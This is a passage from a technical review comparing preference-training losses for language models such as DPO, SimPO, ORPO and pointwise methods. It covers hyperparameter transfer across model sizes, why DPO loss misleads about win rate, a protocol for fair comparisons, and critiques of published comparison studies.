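On chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine shared settings agreed between the 0.6B and 1.7B models and among the three larger models, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. On all eleven benchmarks together, the best shared setting for the 1.7B model was nearly the worst for the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997. Choosing a setting on a small model and using it on a larger one can therefore be worse than picking at random.

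Changing the preference data had a similar effect. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, the regret from using Dolci's best setting was 0 at 0.6B, 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B and 1.00 at both 8B and 14B. The UltraFeedback runs had only 469 updates instead of about 2,031, which may partly explain why a higher learning rate worked better for them. Many of the best values were also at the edge of the grid.

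The 8B and 14B results also test the idea that the ratio of learning rate to β largely determines quality. The best setting for Dolci was a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01, and the best for UltraFeedback was 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.04. Both have a ratio of 10⁻⁴, yet each was the worst of the nine settings on the other dataset. The ratio may help to narrow a search, but settings with the same ratio are not interchangeable.

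Short runs on the target model were a better guide. At 4B, choosing the setting that led after 600 updates gave the best final result. Mahadik and colleagues also simulated automatic search methods on their recorded runs. Methods that used earlier results to choose the next setting beat random search with a budget of about 16 full runs, though the gain varied between model sizes. They did no better than random search with a budget of about two runs.

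### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath give a theoretical reason why the DPO loss is a poor guide to quality. They require two things of any score based only on preference data. When there is just one prompt, one response from the model and one from its opponent, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's response. And in general, each comparison must count in proportion to how often the prompt and the two responses occur. They prove that only a win rate meets both conditions:

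$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(p^*(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. The ordinary win rate takes $h$ to be the identity, and another version takes it to be the log odds.

DPO's loss doesn't have this form, partly because its pairs are fixed, so it doesn't depend on other responses that the model may now write. A model can order the recorded pairs better while shifting probability to a bad response outside the data, as happens in harmful cases of likelihood displacement.

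Fresh data would not completely solve the problem. Zhang and Ranganath consider a prompt with three possible responses. Raters prefer the good one to the middling one 90% of the time, the middling one to the poor one 60% of the time, and the good one to the poor one 93% of the time. Each pair now consists of one response from the trained model and one from the reference. The table gives the probabilities and the resulting loss and win rate at β = 1.

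| Model | Good | Middling | Poor | DPO loss | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 50% |
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.686 | 51% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.860 | 78% |

Model B is far better but has the higher loss. It gives the middling response almost no probability, so that response's implicit reward is far lower than the poor one's. Pairs of these two responses make up only 10% of the data, but their average loss is 3.3. Zhang and Ranganath report losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67%. Their losses match the win rates calculated here, so they probably mixed up some figures, but the order of the models is the same.

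In another of the paper's examples, a model with a lower DPO loss had a slightly lower win rate and a slightly larger KL divergence from the reference. So a model with a higher loss hasn't necessarily given up win rate to stay closer to the reference. DPO's optimum is still the policy that best balances reward against this divergence, but the mismatch affects models that haven't reached the optimum, which includes all real models.

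Researchers should therefore choose checkpoints and settings by win rate and never rank methods by their losses. But the theorem doesn't determine whose preferences should count. If a judge prefers style to accuracy, the win rate reflects that preference. The ranking of imperfect models can also depend on the opponent and on $h$.

The length-controlled win rate estimates how a model would do if its answers were a different length, so it is not strictly a win rate in this sense. It corrects a known bias of the judge, but it does not penalize a model that really is too wordy. The raw win rate and average answer length are therefore worth reporting beside it.

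### A protocol for a fair comparison

Mahadik and colleagues recommend joint tuning, short trial runs and a mix of benchmarks, and Zhang and Ranganath recommend selecting by win rate. The following procedure combines these recommendations with safeguards against the other problems.

1. Train one SFT checkpoint and start every method from it, with the same preference pairs, batch size and token limits. Report the checkpoint's own scores.
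2. Give every method, including DPO, the same number of trials. Search learning rate and β together, over a range of β that suits the scale of each score. If the best value lies at the edge, extend the range and give the other methods as many extra trials. To save compute, train all candidates for about 30% of a run and finish only the better half.
3. Choose settings by win rate against the SFT checkpoint on a separate set of prompts. Leave AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard untouched until all settings are final.
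4. Train each chosen setting again with five new seeds and report the average, without the run that won the search. After a search over 24 full runs, this adds about a fifth to the training cost. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a lead of less than 2 points remains unproven.
5. Compare methods on the same prompts, and include the variation between seeds in the error bars. Decide in advance which comparisons matter and adjust for their number. Comparing seven methods with DPO requires seven tests instead of 28, and the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Permutation tests, which Gorbatovski and colleagues use, can supply the significance values.
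6. Use several chat benchmarks and two judges from different developers, neither of which labelled the training pairs. Generate all answers with the same decoding settings. Report raw and length-controlled win rates, answer lengths and each static benchmark separately, so that an average can't hide a loss of accuracy. Where the judges disagree about the ranking, ask people to compare a sample of the answers.

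## What controlled comparisons found

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that pairwise losses produce better models than pointwise ones, at least when the model and the task are demanding enough. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) concludes that almost no loss improves on plain DPO. Each study used the same recipe for all its methods, but the two studies' recipes have little in common.

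### Summaries and instructions

The table gives each method's best result on the Llama models in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues. The AlpacaEval 2 columns show length-controlled win rates. All figures except the MT-Bench grades are percentages.

| Method | Loss | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
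| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
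| Cal-DPO | mixed | 91.4 | 10.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons, and APO-Zero, a pointwise method, scored highest. A win rate of 91% on 500 summaries has a standard error of 1.3 points, so only ASFT's lower score suggests a real difference. The task is too easy to show whether the other methods differ.

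The methods barely differ on instruction following at 3B either. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores are within 1.1 points of each other, with standard errors of about half a point. All four pairwise methods score higher than the pointwise ones on Arena-Hard, but only by 1.4 points on average, and many of the confidence intervals overlap.

At 8B, models trained with pairwise losses scored higher than those trained with pointwise losses, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Even the lowest pairwise score on AlpacaEval 2, DPO's, was 3.6 points above the highest pointwise score, a gap of about three standard errors. Doing preference training at all mattered more than the choice of loss, since it raised the SFT model's length-controlled win rate by an average of 12 points with a pointwise loss and 17 with a pairwise loss.

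ORPO has the highest length-controlled win rate, but it leads IPO by less than 0.1 points. It leads more clearly in raw win rate, with 28.6% against 23.7% to 25.6% for the other pairwise methods. Part of that lead probably comes from longer answers, because the length correction raised every other method's score by at least two points and slightly lowered ORPO's.

GPT-4 labelled the training pairs, but the MT-Bench scores come from Kimi K2.5, an unrelated model from Moonshot AI. At 8B, all four pairwise methods still score higher than the pointwise ones, though IPO is only 0.06 points ahead of APO-Zero. At 3B, the two groups' averages are almost equal.

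### Mathematics

The maths tests need no judge. The table gives their averages over all six problem sets and, for the 14B model, results on three individual sets. MATH500 and AMC23 contain competition problems.

| Method | Loss | Average, 7B | Average, 14B | GSM8K, 14B | MATH500, 14B | AMC23, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 13.4% | 19.4% | 53.4% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| SFT only | – | 22.2% | 24.0% | 71.6% | 40.1% | 17.2% |
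| DPO | pairwise | 30.2% | 32.8% | 87.3% | 54.7% | 27.6% |
| IPO | pairwise | 30.0% | 32.3% | 86.6% | 54.2% | 26.3% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 28.9% | 31.5% | 85.9% | 54.5% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 29.7% | 32.8% | 86.9% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28.4% | 30.8% | 87.2% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| NCA | pointwise | 28.6% | 30.8% | 86.9% | 50.3% | 25.5% |
| Cal-DPO | mixed | 29.4% | 31.0% | 87.6% | 51.2% | 23.8% |
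| ASFT | pointwise | 29.0% | 30.8% | 83.9% | 51.2% | 24.0% |

At 7B, the pairwise and pointwise methods overlap in performance, with two pointwise methods, Cal-DPO and ASFT, beating the pairwise SimPO. At 14B, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, by 1.5 points on average.

About three quarters of that gap comes from MATH500 and AMC23, which are of middling difficulty for these models. The pairwise methods lead by 3.8 points on MATH500 and 3.1 on AMC23. On GSM8K, Cal-DPO has the highest score and the group averages are almost the same. The two AIME sets are too hard to be informative, as no trained model solved more than 2.5% of either. At 7B, the untrained base model did better on them than any trained one.

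Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard deviations over four random seeds, most of them below half a point. The base model also has a standard deviation, even though it wasn't trained in this study, so the seeds must control how the models sample their answers. The deviations therefore probably don't include variation from retraining.

### Changing the loss while keeping the score

Most of the eight methods differ in more than the loss, so a gap between groups could have other causes. ORPO and ASFT are an exception, because both use the log odds and, without their SFT terms, they differ only in the loss and their best settings. With the 8B model, ORPO beats ASFT by 7.4 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. With the 14B model, it leads by 2.0 points on maths. With the 3B model, their AlpacaEval 2 scores are within 0.1 points of each other.

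Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this test with AlphaPO's score and the forward-KL score, putting each into a pairwise loss in DPO's form and a pointwise loss in ASFT's form. The table shows the average maths results.

| Score | Loss | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | pairwise | 29.5% | 31.6% |
| AlphaPO | pointwise | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Forward KL | pairwise | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Forward KL | pointwise | 26.4% | 27.5% |

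The pairwise loss did better in all four comparisons. The differences at 7B were only 0.2 and 0.3 points, which sampling noise could explain. They were again larger at 14B, at 2.4 and 0.9 points.

The AlphaPO comparison changes more than the loss, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the shape parameter α separately for each loss. At 14B, the best α was 2 for the pairwise loss and 0.5 for the pointwise one, so the two models trained with differently shaped scores. That 0.5 was the smallest α tested at 14B, and a smaller value might have narrowed the gap. The forward-KL comparison at 14B is stricter, because both losses used the same learning rate and β (0.005), and it shows a smaller gap.

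Both scores put the pointwise loss at a disadvantage. A pointwise loss in ASFT's form is meant to push the chosen score above zero, but AlphaPO's score, $\frac{\beta}{\alpha}(1 - p^{-\alpha})$, is negative for every $p$ below 1, and the forward-KL score is always negative. With AlphaPO's score at β = 0.5 and α = 0.5, raising a chosen response's $p$ from 0.4 to 0.8 only raises its score from −0.58 to −0.12. The loss therefore pushes every chosen response up with at least half its maximum strength, however likely the response already is.

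The fixed-score tests are thus good evidence that a badly placed zero point does harm. They are weaker evidence against pointwise losses in general, because Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include a method such as BCO, which estimates its zero point during training and might have done better.

### How much the score matters

DPO and ORPO allow the reverse comparison, because their losses have the same form but DPO scores responses by log ratio and ORPO by log odds. ORPO leads by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. On maths at 14B, both average 32.8%. Neither score is consistently better, which supports the claim by Gorbatovski and colleagues that the type of score is secondary.

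Two results limit this claim. First, SimPO, another pairwise method, scores 1.3 points below DPO on maths at 14B, nearly the average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods. Second, replacing DPO's log ratio with forward KL under a pairwise loss at 14B lowers the average from 32.8% to 28.4%. That 4.4-point drop is almost five times the effect of switching forward KL from a pairwise to a pointwise loss.

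Gorbatovski and colleagues expected forward KL to do badly because its inventors had found that it did. But they also call the ranking structure "the dominant driver of performance", which their figures support only for scores that already work about equally well.

### The permutation tests

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared pairwise and pointwise methods using one-sided permutation tests on the two Llama models trained on UltraFeedback. They subtracted the average score of the four pointwise methods, counting Cal-DPO as pointwise, from that of the four pairwise methods. They then recalculated this difference for every possible division of the eight scores into two groups of four. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one.

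| Measure | Difference at 3B | p | Difference at 8B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +0.49 | 0.057 | +5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | +1.51 | 0.014 | +7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | +1.40 | 0.014 | +4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench | +0.01 | 0.443 | +0.25 | 0.014 |

The p-value 0.014 appears so often because it is the lowest possible. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight methods to label pairwise, including the actual labeling, so p can't be lower than 1/70. It takes this value whenever all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise methods, whatever the margin. On Arena-Hard at 3B, the lowest pairwise score is only 0.4 points above the highest pointwise score, yet p is the same as at 8B.

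The table contains eight tests, and the simplest correction for that many would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. No result could meet that threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. The four results at 8B are also not independent, because they come from the same eight trained models.

A more basic limitation is that the team chose the eight methods rather than sampling them at random from possible losses, and some are closely related. DPO, ORPO and SimPO use the same logistic loss and differ only in their scores and SimPO's margin. A small p-value shows that the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" fit the ordering of these eight methods better than a random split would, but it doesn't establish that a new pairwise loss will beat a new pointwise one.

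Cal-DPO is a borderline case because its loss is mixed. Moving it to the pairwise group would reduce the 8B gap on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.1 to 4.4 points and raise p to 2/56, or 0.036. Leaving it out would give a gap of 5.3 points and a p of 1/35, or 0.029. The pattern at 8B holds either way, though the evidence for it is somewhat weaker.

The tests leave out Mistral 7B and the Qwen models. The same calculation on the average maths scores gives p = 0.043 at 7B and 0.014 at 14B. So pairwise losses tend to rank higher even where the groups overlap.

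### Settings chosen on the reported benchmark

For each method on the Llama models, the AlpacaEval 2 score in the main results is the highest in the whole grid. Gorbatovski and colleagues thus chose their settings on the benchmark they report, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

This probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups, because at 8B the pointwise methods had grids at least as large as the pairwise ones. Based on the stated ranges, the pairwise methods had 7 combinations of β and learning rate for SimPO, 18 each for DPO and IPO, and 24 for ORPO. The pointwise methods had 24 each for ASFT and Cal-DPO, 28 for APO-Zero and 36 for NCA.

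Averaging each method's three best settings reduces the influence of a single lucky run. These averages range from 25.7% to 27.1% for the pairwise methods and from 20.3% to 22.8% for the others, so the groups still don't overlap, and the average gap is 4.5 points. The Arena-Hard and MT-Bench results are a further check because the team did not use them to choose the settings.

### From the first version to the ICML version

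Gorbatovski and colleagues already identified the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses as the key factor in February 2025, in the abstract of their first version. Their evidence then came from only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, because the methods showed no clear difference at 3B. They warned that the pattern might change in larger models and that GPT-based judges could be biased.

Most of the later additions address these warnings. For the 2026 version, Gorbatovski and colleagues added Mistral 7B, the maths experiments with models up to 14B, the fixed-score tests, MT-Bench with a new judge and the permutation tests. They now attribute the pairwise advantage to prompt bias, rather than to larger models making better use of comparisons as they did in the first version. They also limited the claim to fixed preference pairs.

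The description of length normalisation changed too. The first version states that the study normalised probabilities for every method, and the later one says it did so only for methods designed that way. The best Llama scores are identical in both, so probably only the description was corrected and the runs were not repeated. The correction affects a theorem in the first version, which states that as β approaches zero, the gradients of SimPO and DPO point in the same direction. This isn't true in general if SimPO divides by length and DPO does not.

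### Twenty losses under one recipe

Li built the OXRL framework, in which 51 training algorithms share the same code for loading data, updating weights and testing. The experiments took about 240 runs and 235 GPU-hours on H100 chips, and cost roughly $700. Gorbatovski and colleagues used more than 60 times as many GPU-hours, though on older A100s.

In the largest experiment, Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and Li tested the trained models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Li compared each alternative with DPO's average of 49.8% and lowered the significance threshold to 0.05/19, or 0.0026. The table shows the losses already discussed.

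| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| APO | 48.1% | 2.7 | −1.7 | 0.318 |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.115 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

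No loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 50 points for model size, and recommends plain DPO.

The experiment could detect only large improvements. Li states that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but a standard power calculation puts that difference at about 2 standard deviations, or more than 3 after correcting for multiple tests. With DPO's spread, an alternative would need a true advantage of over 7 points to have an 80% chance of passing, so ORPO's 4.1-point lead may be real. ORPO's loss contains an SFT term, and in Li's separate comparison of the main methods at this size, SFT alone scored 54.4%, five points above DPO.

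The fixed settings are another reason for caution. Li reports using each method's published defaults, but lists β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that its best value on maths was 200 times Li's. Li also set SimPO's margin γ to 0.5, which makes γ/β equal to 5, ten times the ratio Meng and colleagues recommended. At that ratio, the push on a pair would fall to half its maximum only once the chosen response's typical token probability was about 150 times the rejected one's. SimPO's last place at 1.5B is therefore weak evidence of how a tuned SimPO would perform.

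Training was also very short. Each run used three epochs of 400 micro-batches with an effective batch size of 8. If a micro-batch holds one prompt, as the settings imply, that is 150 updates on 1,200 examples. In the maths experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, one pass through the data took about 413 updates of 128 pairs each. Differences between the losses may take longer than this to appear, because the losses mainly differ in how they treat pairs the model has already separated.

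Li describes some runs, including Cal-DPO's, as unstable because the loss ended between 10 and 45. This may be a misreading. At β = 0.1, Cal-DPO's two targets are 5 and −5, so its loss starts at about 51 (25 + 25 + 0.69), and a final value of 10 to 45 would be an improvement.

### The seeding fault

During the study, Li discovered that the framework did not pass the random seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data. Runs that should have differed therefore saw the data in the same order and produced identical models. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds.

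After fixing the fault, Li retrained the five main offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Their order stayed the same, but DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. Using a single data order had overstated SimPO's average by almost five points, which is more than most of the differences between the 20 losses.

It is unclear how far the fault affected the 20-loss experiment. For twelve of the losses, the final loss value was exactly the same in all five runs, which suggests identical training. Yet every method has a spread in accuracy, although greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token) should give identical models identical scores. The standard deviations used in the significance tests are therefore hard to interpret.

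### SimPO's rise at 7B

Li claims that the ranking reverses with model size. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, where "strict" counts only answers in the required format and "flexible" accepts a number in other formats.

| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
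| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict matching, SimPO goes from last at the three smaller sizes to first at 7B. Under flexible matching at 7B, it is fourth of five, and DPO is first. Li attributes the reversal largely to format and considers SimPO's answers exceptionally well formatted. But the SimPO model may instead keep writing after it gives a correct answer. It could then pass the strict test and fail the flexible one, because the flexible rule in the standard test software takes the last number in the output.

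Format also explains the low scores at 3B. The untrained 3B model scored 62.9% under flexible matching but 10.7% under strict matching, so the 3B column mostly measures whether a model learned the format.

The 7B results come from before the seeding fix, so each is in effect a single run. SimPO's lead over DPO is 2.0 points under strict matching, which is smaller than the 4.0-point difference between DPO's two corrected runs at 3B. Li also used LoRA at 7B but trained all the weights in the main comparison at smaller sizes. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li used LoRA at 3B too and got similar results. But SFT took about 330 minutes at 7B and 12 minutes at 3B, a much larger difference than model size would explain, so the 7B runs may have differed in some other way.

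Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested DPO, IPO and SimPO on GSM8K, using a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. The methods scored 83.0%, 82.4% and 78.9% respectively. Li's flexible scores have the same order, and in both studies SimPO is about 4 points behind DPO. The studies used different data, starting points and settings, so their agreement makes it unlikely that SimPO really becomes the best method at 7B.

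### Results beyond the training task

Li also tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and an online reinforcement learning method all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, although they had been up to 19 points apart on GSM8K. Their order on MATH is probably due to chance, because a score of 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of 0.6 points, though Li describes it as another reversal. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' average scores differed by less than half a point and were close to the untrained model's.

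This suggests that a short training run on school maths teaches a model little that carries over to other tasks, whatever the loss. The loss may still matter for harder problems. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on a broader and much larger collection of solutions and found the largest differences between methods on competition problems.

### Other evidence

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), is a larger study, covering 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs according to Li. It varied tasks, rewards and hyperparameters, but Li notes that it used only one model size. It therefore can't show whether the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses grows with model size.

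Hugging Face reportedly chose APO, the family of anchored losses that includes APO-Zero, for SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model. This would be compatible with the results at 3B, where pointwise losses did about as well as pairwise ones, but a choice made for one model and one dataset can't replace a controlled comparison.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

Neither study gives a strong reason to replace DPO. In Li's experiment, no alternative was significantly better. In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO had the highest maths average at both model sizes, though ORPO practically tied with it at 14B. On the 8B model, DPO was within 1.5 points of the best length-controlled win rate. Both studies also found that results from small models are poor predictors of results from larger ones.

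The comparisons conflict most directly over how much the loss matters. Li estimated a difference of one point, while Gorbatovski and colleagues measured a five-point gap at 8B parameters. Much of this conflict comes from model size. Li tested the 20 losses only at 1.5B, and the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues also suggest there would be little difference between pairwise and pointwise losses at that size.

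Li found no clear advantage for pairwise methods. At 1.5B, KTO did slightly better than DPO and APO slightly worse, but neither difference was significant. At 7B, KTO was the only pointwise method compared. It scored below all three pairwise methods under strict matching but above SimPO under flexible matching. This is compatible with Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that the pairwise and pointwise groups overlapped on maths at 7B.

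The separation at 8B and 14B therefore depends on one team's experiments. Li's study can't confirm or refute this separation because the study included no model above 7B and no chat benchmarks. An independent test would need several tuned methods of each kind, including pointwise ones with an adjustable zero point, and repeated training runs on a model of at least 14B.

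## Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise losses helped most on tasks of medium difficulty. They attribute this to prompt bias, the average score a model gives to all responses to one prompt. Their explanation fits much of their data, but several others do too.

### The prompt-bias hypothesis

Some prompts have higher-scoring responses than others, whatever the quality of the responses. With log odds this is already true before preference training. If a model's typical answers to a factual question have a length-normalised probability of 0.8 and its typical short stories have 0.3, the answers score about 1.39 and the stories about −0.85. Gorbatovski and colleagues define the prompt bias as

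$$b_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big]$$

where the average covers the responses recorded for prompt $x$. Their argument has four steps.

1. Once a model ranks some responses to a prompt correctly, further training can change its scores in two ways. It can correct or widen the gaps between responses, or it can move all the scores for the prompt up or down together, which changes the prompt bias but not the order.
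2. A pointwise loss usually falls when both scores of a pair move towards positions on either side of its zero point, so part of the training goes into removing the prompt bias. A pairwise loss is unaffected by a common shift.
3. Removing the bias takes up some of the model's capacity, which could otherwise have gone into pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.
4. If a task is very hard for the model, it lacks the capacity to remove the bias, so both kinds of loss do about equally well. If the task is very easy, the model can remove the bias and still rank the pairs. Only in between does a pointwise loss reduce quality.

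Gorbatovski and colleagues consider summarizing Reddit posts easy for the 3B Llama model. They consider UltraFeedback hard for that model and moderately difficult for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On Mistral, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, although SimPO's length-controlled win rate was only 0.6 points above Cal-DPO's.

They leave open whether removing prompt bias is good or bad in itself. Removing it may still be useful, because keeping a pair's average score near zero can also limit likelihood displacement.

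### Measuring prompt bias

The study measures prompt bias with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a statistic that compares variation between groups with variation inside them. Here each group is the two scores of one preference pair. If $\hat{b}(x)$ is the average of the two scores, then

$$\text{ICC} = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{Var}\big[\hat{b}(x)\big]}{\text{Var}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big]} - 1$$

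The variance in the numerator is over prompts, and the one in the denominator is over all the scores. If $B$ is the variance of the pair averages and $W$ is the average squared distance of a score from its pair's average, the total variance is $B + W$ and the formula simplifies to $(B - W)/(B + W)$. The ICC is −1 if every pair has the same average, and it approaches 1 if nearly all the variation is between prompts. The table gives the ICC for four sets of three pairs.

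| Scores of the three pairs | $B$ | $W$ | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), (1, 0), (−1, −2) | 2.67 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| (1.75, 0.75), (0.75, −0.25), (−0.25, −1.25) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| (0.5, −0.5) three times | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| (4.5, 0.5), (2.5, −1.5), (0.5, −3.5) | 2.67 | 4 | −0.20 |

Across the first three rows, the gaps stay the same while prompt bias falls. The last row has the same pair averages as the first, and its ICC is much lower only because the gaps are wider. A low ICC can therefore mean that a model has little prompt bias or that it separates the responses strongly.

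### The toy experiment

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a problem small enough to repeat 1,000 times with different random seeds. Each run had 2,000 samples, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each sample had a "prompt" $x$, which was a random number between 0 and 1, and two "responses" with random qualities between 0 and 1. They subtracted the pair's average quality from the quality of each response. In the biased condition, they then added 0.9 to both results whenever $x$ was below 0.5. The response with the higher resulting value $y$ was the chosen one.

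For example, the subtraction turns qualities of 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.2 and −0.2. These values stay the same, on either side of zero, if $x$ is 0.7, but become 1.1 and 0.7 if $x$ is 0.3. The order is the same in both cases, but when $x$ is 0.3, a pointwise loss with its zero point at 0 pushes the rejected response's score far down.

A network with one hidden layer took $x$ and $y$ and produced a score. The team varied the network's capacity by giving the layer 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8 units. They fixed β at 1 and picked the best of seven learning rates for each configuration. DPO, SimPO and ORPO count as one method here because the network produces the score directly. The other methods were IPO and the four pointwise ones. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher.

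| | No bias | Bias of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 1 unit | the same for all methods | largely overlapping error bars |
| Accuracy, 3 units | the same for all methods | pairwise methods higher |
| Accuracy, more than 4 units | the same for all methods | methods converge at a high level |
| ICC | approaches −1 as units are added | levels off higher for pairwise methods, falls further for pointwise ones |

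With three units, the pointwise methods removed more bias than with one unit and fell behind the pairwise methods in accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. For comparison, a network that outputs $y$ would have an ICC of 0.66 on the biased data, and one that also subtracted the 0.9 where needed would have an ICC of −1.

The fixed β is probably not the reason for the gap. The first version of the study had a simpler toy experiment, with 100 runs per configuration, in which the team tuned both β and the learning rate. The pairwise loss again did better than the pointwise loss with three units and about as well with one.

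But the experiment is weak evidence about capacity. Because $y$ is an input and never falls below −0.5, a single hidden unit that outputs $y + 0.5$ ranks every pair correctly, so all the networks had enough capacity for ranking. Three units are enough to rank the pairs and remove nearly all the bias, with one unit passing on $y$ and two forming a steep ramp at $x = 0.5$. Where the gap was clear, the network could in principle have done both, so the pointwise methods probably did worse because training didn't find that solution.

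### Prompt bias in the trained language models

Gorbatovski and colleagues also computed the ICC for the best Llama model from each method, on training and validation pairs. At 8B, the ICC was higher for the pairwise methods, as the hypothesis predicts. At 3B, the results were mixed on both UltraFeedback and the summaries.

The mixed result on summaries is a problem for the hypothesis. In the toy experiment, the task was easy for large networks, and pointwise losses removed most of the bias. If summaries are easy for the 3B model, its pointwise versions should have a clearly lower ICC than its pairwise ones. They don't, possibly because the best β for the pointwise methods on this task was so small that their losses were almost pairwise.

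The result at 8B is only a correlation. The choice of loss could affect both the ICC and answer quality without prompt bias causing the difference in quality. Wider gaps between chosen and rejected responses would also lower the pointwise models' ICC.

It is also unclear what bias most of these methods had to remove. NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero use the log ratio to the reference policy. This log ratio is zero for every response when training starts, so these methods can only limit a bias that develops during training. ASFT uses log odds, which already differ between prompts at the start, and it was the weakest method at 8B. This result fits the hypothesis, but it comes from only one method.

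### Difficulty and the size of the gap

The hypothesis predicts a gap at intermediate difficulty, but Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't measure difficulty independently of the results, so any setup without a gap can be classed as too easy or too hard. The SFT model's score before preference training gives a rough independent measure. On Arena-Hard it was 1.4% for Llama 3B, 2.4% for Mistral 7B and 2.6% for Llama 8B, so the two models with a clear gap started out stronger. But three models are too few to establish where the intermediate range begins or ends.

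Gaps in win rate also tend to shrink near 0% and 100%, because the same advantage in ability produces a smaller difference in percentage points there. On the 8B model, the pairwise methods averaged 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and the pointwise methods 22.6%, a difference of 0.27 in the log odds of winning. The same difference in log odds would produce a gap of about 3 points at the 3B model's level on AlpacaEval 2 and about 2 points on the summaries, but the measured gaps were only 0.5 and 0.35 points. This statistical effect therefore doesn't fully explain the smaller gaps, which favours the view that the pairwise advantage depends on the model and the task.

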